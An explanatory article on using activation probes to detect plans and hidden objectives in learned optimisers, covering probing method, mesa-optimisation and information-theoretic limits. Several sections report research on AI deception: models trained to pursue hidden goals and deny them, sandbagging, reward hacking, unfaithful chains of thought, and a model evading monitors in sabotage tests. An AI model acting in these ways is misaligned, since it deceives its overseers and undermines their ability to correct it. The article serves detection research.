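# Probing learned optimisers and planners: what activation probes can show, and their limits

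## What a probe is, and what a learned optimiser is

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the numbers inside a neural network. If the probe predicts the property well on examples it wasn't trained on, those numbers contain information about that property. Probes are a standard tool in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do.

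A learned optimiser is a trained network that works out good solutions by some criterion as it runs. A game-playing network that compares several lines of play before each move would be one. Training can produce this procedure without programmers writing it, and then neither the procedure nor the criterion appears in the code. Probes are among the simplest tools for finding out whether a network contains either.

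### Layers and activations

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or codes that stand for words. The first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The second layer does the same to the results with its own weights, and so on to the output. Modern architectures are more complicated, but not in ways that matter for probing. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the intermediate results change with every input. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

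Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small relative of the GPT language models, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It has 8 layers and a 512-dimensional hidden space, according to *Probing*, a set of course notes by Chowdhury and Bompilwar (2024). Each layer therefore yields 512 numbers after every move, and a 60-move game produces about a quarter of a million in total. The numbers have no labels, so a researcher who wants to know whether the network keeps track of who holds a particular square has to work it out from their values.

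### The probing procedure

Suppose a network reads film reviews and classifies them as favourable or unfavourable. Its training never mentioned grammar. Do its activations nevertheless distinguish nouns from other words? Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, uses an example much like this one to define the method, which comes down to six steps:

1. Choose a property, here whether a word is a noun. The researcher has to name it in advance, so an ordinary probe will not turn up a property that nobody thought to look for.
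2. Label examples. Collect sentences and mark each word 1 for a noun and 0 for anything else. These labels have nothing to do with the favourable/unfavourable labels from the network's own training.
3. Freeze the network, so that fitting the probe cannot alter the thing it measures.
4. Record activations. Run the network on every sentence and save, for each word, the vector at one chosen layer.
5. Fit the probe, adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.
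6. Test it on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in the fitting.

The last step guards against memorisation. A layer can have more numbers than the researcher has examples, and a probe with that many weights can fit almost any set of labels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, had this problem with the image network Inception v3, whose first few layers have a few million features each. A single probe there can take up gigabytes, so they fitted their probes on a random subset of the features. The test data should also differ in content from the training data. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They fitted their probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games from a different set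 of levels.

In Belinkov's notation, the probe's score depends on the probe, the network, and the data used to train each. A figure like "90% on nouns" therefore describes all of these together. Using different probing sentences may change the figure even if the network stays the same.

The commonest kind of probe is the linear probe. For a yes-or-no property it has this form:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

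Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the bias. The expression w · h is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The total, w · h + b, is called the logit and can be any number. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the logit to a number between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as a probability.

In a toy layer with only two numbers, a word might have the activation h = (2, −1), and fitting might produce w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The logit is then 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5. Since sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, the probe gives the word about an 82% chance of being a noun.

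Fitting adjusts the probe's weights w and bias b to lower the average penalty over the training examples. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) when the true label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0, where p is the probability the probe gives to label 1. If the probe gives a word a 0.82 probability of being a noun, the penalty is about 0.20 if the word is a noun and about 1.7 if it isn't. Alain and Bengio note that this is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

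Geometrically, the weights w define a direction in activation space, and the logit depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies. In the toy case, every point on the line 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ = 1 gets a probability of one half, with predicted nouns on one side and everything else on the other. In Othello-GPT, the line would become a flat surface in 512-dimensional space.

For a property with several classes, the probe has one set of weights per class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. For a numerical property, such as the number of moves left in a game, the researcher drops the sigmoid and uses w · h + b as the prediction. Non-linear probes put one or more extra layers between the activation and the prediction. They can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses, but they make it harder to tell how much of the computation happens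 in the probe rather than in the model.

### Scores

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. It is easy to inflate when one class is much more common than the other. Suppose a game board has 100 squares, and boxes will be pushed off only 5 of them. A probe that ignores its input and always predicts that no box will be pushed off a square is 95% accurate.

Macro F1 exposes this. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right, recall is the share of the class's true members that the probe labels correctly, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The lazy probe above gets an F1 of 0.97 on "never" and 0 on "pushed", for a macro F1 of about 0.49. Bush and colleagues chose macro F1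 because most squares on a Sokoban board are labelled "never". A second formula is also called macro F1, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that it can give misleadingly high scores to heavily biased classifiers when the classes are unbalanced, and recommends the version given here.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly drawn positive example higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off the researcher chooses between positive and negative.

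For numerical properties, the usual score is R-squared, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than predicting the average every time. It can be negative on held-out data.

### Where probes came from

The word "probe" in this sense comes from Alain and Bengio, who compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They asked how easily a linear probe could recover the correct class from each layer of an image classifier. In ResNet-50, the probe's error was 99% on the raw input and 31% after the last block of layers. It fell at almost every step in between and rose only once, by one percentage point. They found this surprising because training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable.

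Language researchers had begun similar experiments slightly earlier. Belinkov traces the first to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight looked for grammar in the hidden states of a translation network that had no grammar built in. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019.

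Belinkov's review gathered the criticisms of probing that followed, including those about missing baselines, the choice of classifier, and the fact that a network may never use a property that a probe can read. He concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a network's representations are hard to defend, but that probes with proper controls can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another.

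### Learned optimisers

The standard account of learned optimisers is Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for ones that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents.

Training fits the definition because a learning algorithm searches through possible settings of a network's weights for ones that do well on a measure the programmers chose, such as expected reward in a game. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm the base optimiser and the measure the base objective. The trained network is usually not an optimiser itself. An image classifier, on their account, is the product of optimisation but does not, in general, perform any. But a trained network could also contain a planning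 algorithm that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and picks the one it predicts will turn out best. The network would then be a second optimiser with its own criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call this second optimiser a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word they gloss as "below", as the counterpart to "meta") and its criterion the mesa-objective. Nobody writes down the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance during training.

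A mesa-optimiser is the network itself running an optimisation algorithm, not a small agent inside it. A system can also behave effectively without being an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no algorithm, because its designer did the searching beforehand. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, which is why a tool that reads internal activations is relevant.

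Their definition is demanding, though. A network might reach good solutions through a pile of learned shortcuts that resemble fragments of a search, with no objective function that anyone could point to. For experimental purposes it is more practical to count such networks too, since whether a network really compares candidates is often the very thing an experiment is trying to establish. In this wider sense a learned optimiser is any trained network that searches for or computes good solutions by some criterion when it runs. (The phrase also names networks whose job is to update other networks' weights, as in the work of Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, which is a different subject.)

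### Why readable weights do not make a readable system

Anyone with a full copy of a network can read every weight and record every activation on any input. Neural networks are still called black boxes because the weights and activations come with no description of the procedure they carry out. Barez and colleagues attribute this to the training process, in which people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

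A conventional chess program searches through lines of play, and a programmer who opens its source code can find the function that scores positions and see what it rewards. If a network has learned to do something similar, the equivalent of that function may be spread across many weights, some of which also serve other purposes. Watching the network play is of limited help because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical behaviour can run on radically different computations. TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues mention, is an intermediate case. Its designers built a tree search into the network's architecture, so they at least know where the search happens. If a network had learned its search instead, its designers would not have that starting point.

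Three terms describe what a researcher might hope to find inside:

- A plan is a sequence of future actions that a system holds internally before taking them.
- Search is generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing among them.
- An objective is the outcome or criterion by which a system selects its actions, which may differ from the one its programmers trained it on.

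A thought experiment from Hubinger and colleagues shows that having a plan, finding it by search and pursuing a particular objective are separate properties. A network is trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. If the network's activations contain the whole route before the first step, it has a plan. It may have found that plan through search, by comparing routes, or it may have recognised a familiar layout and recalled what worked before. Knowing that the network has a plan and how it produced it would still not establish its objective. It could be selecting routes that lead to doors or routes that lead to red things. Its behaviour in training would be the same either way, but would differ in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

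## The argument for probing learned optimisers

Researchers who probe a network for plans or objectives want to find out what it is going to do, and to what end, before it acts. The case for expecting this to work has five premises:

1. Behaviour leaves open which plan or objective produced it.
2. A system that selects actions by a plan or target must carry information about that plan or target while it runs.
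3. A simple probe can read that information.
4. Researchers can get trustworthy labels to train the probe on.
5. The probe's readings will stay correct in the cases where behaviour does not settle the matter.

If all five premises hold, probes can reveal a system's plans and objectives before they show in its actions. Premise 1 is close to certain. Most of the doubt concerns premises 4 and 5.

### Premise 1: behaviour leaves the plan and objective open

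A system's actions are always consistent with more than one objective, and the maze agent that trained only on red doors is one case of this problem. An objective that rates all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour. A system that always picks the best action by some criterion also acts exactly like one that always picks the worst action by the reverse of that criterion. An observer can therefore infer an objective from actions only by assuming something about how well the system pursues it.

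In a more practical example, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that both deny having a particular hidden goal when a user asks. Researchers had trained only one of them to have that goal, so only its denial is false. A reader could not tell the two models apart from their answers.

More behavioural tests would help. For the maze agent, one maze with a blue door and a red chair would show which objective it has. Nobody would need to distinguish two objectives that led to the same actions in every situation that will ever come up. But the premise is hard to dispute if it is limited to situations that will come up but that testers have not staged, perhaps because nobody thought of them or because nobody could build a convincing imitation. A system that can distinguish a test from real use might also behave well only in the test.

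### Premise 2: a system that plans must carry its plan

If a network correctly chooses different next actions for two inputs, its activations must differ between those inputs at every layer. Otherwise, the later layers would receive identical numbers and produce identical actions. So a maze agent that walks straight to a piece of cheese, wherever it lies, must have activations that depend on the cheese's location.

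This only covers the next action, though. An agent that sees the whole maze at every step could reach the cheese every time by working out one move, then starting again. A probe would find no plan in this agent because it never represents the rest of the route.

Looking ahead becomes necessary when the right first move depends on later ones. In Sokoban the player can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. A rule like "never push a box into a corner" handles the simplest traps. But where the order of a dozen pushes decides whether the level is still solvable, it is hard to see how a network could succeed reliably without computing something about the later pushes first. (That something needn't look like a square-by-square route.)

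The premise is much stronger for plans and target locations than for the objective behind them, because the objective may be the same on every input. A thermostat's target temperature is a fixed setting, and only the measured temperature changes from moment to moment. Similarly, a network that always heads for cheese could have that preference built into its weights. Its activations would vary with the cheese's location, but they would not need to mark cheese as the target, since cheese is always the target. A probe learns from contrasts between examples that have a property and examples that lack it, and here there would be no contrast.

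### The dispute over optimisers and heuristics

What a probe can find also depends on what kind of machinery training produces, and researchers disagree about what to expect. Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons to expect distinct optimisers. A network that searches as it runs can handle situations its training didn't cover, and a short search procedure can replace a very long list of rules, which matters if training favours simple solutions. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed an approach that relies on capable systems containing a general-purpose search process, with a target separate enough that a researcher could find and replace it. If such systems exist, their objective has a definite location.

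Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the first transformative AI systems will be like this. He argues that search takes more computation than heuristics, and that training selects strongly for computational efficiency. Other sceptics argue that a tree search repeats the same operation many times, while a feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so it would need a separate copy of the operation in every layer. They compare a trained network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, whose instincts were shaped by years of explicit calculation but who can do very little of it in that second. On this view, a network contains a stack of heuristics with fragments of search mixed in, and it may use quite different heuristics for chess and for Go.

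Defenders of search reply that the argument about computation applies only to brute-force search, which generates huge numbers of candidates and discards most of them. Search that starts from the constraints of the problem and narrows down would need far less computation. Some add that networks can pack many functions into the same weights, so repeating a generally useful procedure in every layer may be feasible. They also point to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series, language models that get better results by working on a problem for longer. Shah is not persuaded, because in his view getting better results from longer thinking is a long way from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could locate and replace.

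The dispute matters less for probing plans than for probing objectives. A set of heuristics can still select a route several steps ahead, and a probe can detect that route regardless of what produced it. But if no part of the network represents the objective, there is nothing definite for a probe to detect, and a high score might reflect just one of many heuristics.

### Premise 3: a simple probe can read the information

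There is good reason to expect linear probes to work, because they take weighted sums of activations, as network layers do. If the next layer uses a property directly, some weighted sum should track that property.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tried to predict whether a reasoning model's final response would be safe or unsafe. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A linear probe on activations from the chain of thought significantly outperformed every method that used the text, including human readers and highly capable language models. It also made accurate predictions before the reasoning was complete.

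The information isn't always in one place, however. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four multiple-choice answers a reasoning model would eventually give, using activations from partway through its reasoning. Linear probes that read a single token (a word or piece of a word) performed near chance at every layer and position, but attention probes succeeded. An attention probe learns to weight each token's activation according to its contents, and predicts from the weighted total. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a single token is unlikely to encode the answer consistently, because the model's leaning towards an answer shifts at particular tokens.

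A researcher who had stopped at linear probes might have concluded that the activations held no information about the answer. Failure with one kind of probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. Researchers can try a more powerful probe, but if the activations encode only the layout of a maze, a powerful enough probe might solve the maze itself and output a route that the network never computed. Premise 3 has held often enough to be a reasonable working assumption, but researchers have to check it for each network and each property.

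### Premise 4: trustworthy labels

Researchers can often label an agent's plans by letting it finish its game and then marking each earlier moment with what it went on to do. This works as long as the agent carries out its plans, but it gives no label for a plan that the agent abandoned.

Using a system's behaviour to label a probe's training data is circular when the probe is meant to detect something the system might conceal. Suppose a researcher wants a probe for dishonest answers and creates the labels by reading the answers. If a model lies well enough to fool the researcher, its lies are labelled honest, and training penalises the probe for flagging them. A probe can sometimes outperform its labels when the errors are rare and random, but these errors occur in exactly the cases the probe is meant to detect.

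The way out is to build cases in which researchers know the truth because they put it there. Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted to label statements that a model makes while believing them to be false, and they accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result that states it.
- The model gives the answer reliably when nothing pushes it towards a different one. For multiple-choice questions, they required the same letter in ten runs out of ten, and then added a hint that favoured another letter.
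- The model performs well on training data that it could only have learned by absorbing the fact.

The last of these covers model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known trait. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight, all versions of the 27-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.6, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it when asked. One fabricates citations on AI-safety questions. Another steers users who ask about graphics chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but only if its instructions identify them as enterprise customers.

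Labels of this kind are only as reliable as the training behind them. On an organism called math-sandbagger (sandbagging is deliberate underperformance), the probe reached an AUC of 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal in that context. The AUC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, and they checked their explanation with a separate tool for interpreting activations. They may well be right, but investigating a poor probe score cast doubt on the label that was supposed to check the probe.

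A second worry is that the organisms may be unrealistic, because all eight got their goals from small add-ons to one existing model. A goal that emerged over the whole of training might look different in the activations, and a probe that detects the added goals could miss it.

### Premise 5: readings that hold where behaviour is silent

The hidden-goal experiment also directly tests whether a probe trained on cases with checkable answers works on cases without them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood that the conversation exposes. They applied the probes to denials of hidden goals, where nothing in the conversation shows whether the denial is true. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for the reply "Yes" with its score for "No".

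The probe's AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms. It was 99.5% on the two models that give the same denial, one truthfully and one not, where the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This is the best evidence for premise 5, because the transcripts had the same structure and the researchers had removed the chain of thought. But it took a powerful probe, a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers at once, so it is weaker evidence that *simple* probes are enough.

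There are other reasons for caution. The researchers kept only lies that a second language model had flagged by reading the chain of thought. So the test didn't measure how well the probe detects lies that leave no trace in that reasoning, even though the probe never saw it. Another method takes much less work and did about as well. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" after the question about truthfulness, and its median AUC over the eight organisms was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

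The probe had a different problem with the Bird Labs organism. When the model denied its hidden goal to enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When it denied the goal to free users, for whom it behaves like the original model, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. Premise 2 covers only information about an objective that is at work during the run. If a harmful objective becomes active only in rare circumstances, a probe may find no sign of it the rest of the time.

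*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a set of experiments on sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, gives a more general reason for doubt. Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as revealing instructions or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points. Some of the original accuracy had therefore come from evidence that anyone could have read. Changes in the input can also make probes less accurate. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes struggle when inputs get much longer. Premise 5 has held in some carefully built cases, but nobody can assume it for a new system.

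### What a probe adds to reading outputs

Even an accurate probe is redundant if someone could get the same information by reading the system's output. A small 2026 experiment on reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers did not intend) illustrates this. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on arithmetic problems and planted a bug in the program that marked its answers, so that it also accepted the total obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus.

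At first the model never found the bug. The experimenter then printed the wrong total in the prompt as a hint, included an example of copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model stopped doing arithmetic and copied the hint every time.

A linear probe separated hacked from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998. But checking whether the answer matched the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the model had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was 0.565, barely better than guessing. The experimenter then tried to produce a hack that was harder to spot by requiring several lines of working, but the model learned to do the sums instead, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. These results show that a near-perfect probe can have no practical use. They don't show that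 disguised hacks are rare in larger systems, because they come from one tiny model on one artificial task, with a single run of each version.

Josh Engels, one of the researchers on the Gemini study, thinks that a language model is usually a better classifier than a probe. He lists four situations in which a probe may have the edge:

- Cost matters, because a probe reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway.
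- The property is something like deception, so the model's output may not be trustworthy.
- The model has the relevant knowledge, but it is hard to write a prompt that draws out exactly the right distinction. Labelled examples can convey it instead.
- The model's activations reflect its confidence better than its stated confidence does.

There is strong evidence that probes need little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports probes that matched the performance of medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used linear probes to detect attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with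 almost no extra computation. For learned optimisers, though, whether the system's output can be trusted matters more than the savings in computation, because a system with a concealed objective may produce misleading output.

### What a probe adds to reading the chain of thought

Another alternative, with reasoning models, is to read the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this is potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A probe for a plan seems unnecessary if the model writes the plan out in English, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which also recommends the method, warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile.

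A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers at Anthropic in 2025 gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

Boppana and colleagues measured how much later a model's answer can become clear from its text than from its activations. At successive points in the reasoning, they compared their attention probes with a second language model that read the text so far and judged whether it indicated a final answer. On MMLU, a benchmark that mostly tests recall, the probes could predict the answer early in the reasoning, long before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes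 and the second model improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. Probing therefore had a larger advantage on MMLU, where the model hardly needed to reason. On that benchmark, interrupting the model and asking for its answer also revealed the answer early, without any probe.

That pattern is moderately reassuring about difficult plans, which a model may have to work out in writing. But the situation is getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past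 OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall. Even so, it concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published that November, supports this conclusion. It reports that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve what models can do without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more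 capable.

Probes are an obvious candidate to fill the gap, and they have done well against monitors that see a model's actions but not its reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office tasks in which some agents are also told to pursue a hidden side task, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe reached an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. The wider record is mixed, however. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite an earlier study in which probes were ineffective on models with hidden goals, and another in which access to a model's internals did not measurably help an automated auditor.

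## Decodable information and what a probe's score measures

When a probe predicts an agent's route through a maze, researchers often report, correctly, that the agent's activations contain information about the route. A picture of the maze also contains this information. The walls, start and exit determine the shortest route, so anyone with enough patience could work it out from the pixels. Researchers usually want to know how much of that work the network has already done, and a probe's score helps answer this only when compared with other scores.

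### Why "contains information" is a weak claim

The standard measure of information is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y), the entropy of Y, is the uncertainty about Y in bits. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose Y is the correct first move in a set of mazes, and it is up, down, left or right equally often, so H(Y) is 2 bits. If X is a picture of the maze, it determines the correct move, so H(Y | X) is zero and X contains the full 2 bits of information about Y.

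The data-processing inequality is a theorem about computing something from X. For any function f,

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Each layer of a network with fixed weights is a function of the input, so it can lose information about Y but can't hold more than the input does. A recurrent network carries activations from one time step to the next, so its activations depend on everything it has received so far. They can hold more information about an object that has moved out of view than the current frame does, but never more than all the frames so far together.

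Mutual information measures what is available to an ideal observer who already knows how inputs and labels are related and has unlimited time to calculate. That observer would learn nothing from the weights, even though training has stored so much in them.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to the language model BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If BERT produces different activations for every sentence, which is almost certain, then the activations determine the sentence. The inequality then applies in both directions, so the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that looking for syntax in BERT is "nonsensical" because researchers already know the answer.

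What the layers do change is how easily a probe can read Y.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave "easily" a precise meaning. One of their examples is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard measure the messages are full of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code. For an analyst who can't break it, they are useless. Usable information therefore depends on a class of predictors, V, which represents what the reader is able to compute. In probing, V might be all linear probes on a given layer. The definition has three parts:

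- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) that any predictor f in V can reach.
- H_V(Y) is the lowest average that a predictor in V can reach without seeing X.
- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is the usable information.

The cross-entropy penalty, in bits, is −log₂ f(y | x). Usable information is how much the activations lower the best achievable penalty. For a yes-or-no property that holds half the time, guessing gives a penalty of 1 bit per example. If the best linear probe lowers the penalty to 0.3 bits, the layer has 0.7 bits of information that linear probes can use.

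When V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. When V is a form of linear regression, usable information equals R-squared multiplied by the variance of Y, so R-squared also measures usable information. Unlike mutual information, usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing the data can increase it. Decrypting a message does this, and a network layer can too, which is how Alain and Bengio's linear probes could improve from one layer to the next. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly non-linear encoding of a property can have high mutual information with it but little usable information about it.

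In practice, nobody knows the lowest achievable penalty, so researchers use a fitted probe's penalty on held-out data instead. Xu and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate improves with more examples, though their guarantee is weaker for more flexible classes of predictor. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that probes are also sensitive to choices such as the optimiser, the handling of unbalanced classes and the split between training and test data.

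### A worked example with two bits

Suppose a layer consists of two numbers, a and b, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Y is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The activations determine Y, so they hold 1 bit of information about it.

A linear probe predicts 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero. To be right every time, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

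- c < 0, for a = 0 and b = 0
- w₁ + c > 0, for a = 1 and b = 0
- w₂ + c > 0, for a = 0 and b = 1
- w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, for a = 1 and b = 1

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. No weights satisfy both, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. Although this accuracy is above chance, the layer has 0 bits of information that a linear probe can use, because the probe minimises cross-entropy by setting every weight to zero and predicting a probability of one half each time.

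A small non-linear probe predicts with 100% accuracy whether two bits, a and b, differ. It needs only two hidden units, max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), whose sum is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

Neither result shows whether the network compared the bits. The layer holds the two bits separately, and the non-linear probe compared them itself. The linear probe's failure doesn't rule out a later comparison by the network, because its next layer could use the same two hidden units.

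If we add a third number to the layer, max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1, a linear probe gets 100%, because subtracting twice this number from a + b gives exactly Y. The new unit doesn't itself compute whether the bits differ. Any unit would have worked as long as its output was not just a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant. A unit with random weights can easily meet that condition, so a linear probe can get a perfect score even on an untrained network.

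### Baseline probes

One remedy is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If a linear probe gets 90% on a layer and 88% on the pixels, the layers in between have done little to make the property easier to read. Bush and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their Sokoban study, using probes that received only the board as input. Belinkov describes another comparison, with a model trained specifically to predict the property from the input. That model's score gives a rough idea of how well any probe could have done.

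Conditional usable information measures how much usable information the activations add to another variable, such as the input. This is closer to the question about the maze agent, because the pixels already contain the route and we want to know what the network has contributed.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a system that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They trained strong probes on both and measured the difference in bits. For parts of speech, BERT was ahead in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, where context matters more, it was ahead in all eleven, but by no more than about 12% of the total uncertainty. Several of the part-of-speech differences were negative, which the data-processing inequality rules out, because BERT's activations determine the word and hence its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues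 attribute the negative results to learning from finite data, which is also a reason to be cautious about small differences between a probe and its baseline.

Another baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture, which shows how much a probe can read from the architecture and the input alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model with two layers that turn fixed word vectors into context-dependent ones. A linear probe for parts of speech got 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. It got 96.3% on a version that kept ELMo's word vectors but processed them with an untrained network, so training the two layers added less than one percentage point to the probe's accuracy.

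*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and randomises all the weights in a BERT model. A simple probe could still predict the reviewers' sentiment, with some success, from the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard methods appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper also recommends more targeted comparisons, such as randising only some blocks of a network or using checkpoints from partway through training. These can separate, for example, what was already in the word vectors from what later layers added.

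### Control tasks and selectivity

Baseline probes keep the labels and change what the probe reads. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the activations and change the labels. For parts of speech, the procedure has four steps:

1. For every distinct word in the corpus, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in roughly the proportions in which the tags really occur.
2. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word has that word's random tag, whatever the context.
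3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the original probe. The difference is the selectivity.

If "dog" happens to draw "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag, so control accuracy indicates how much a probe could achieve by memorisation. These are the results on ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent:

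| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and accuracy on random tags by more than 21 points. A score of 97.3% from that probe is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe can get 92.8% on tags that have nothing to do with grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units restores much of the selectivity and loses almost no accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity.

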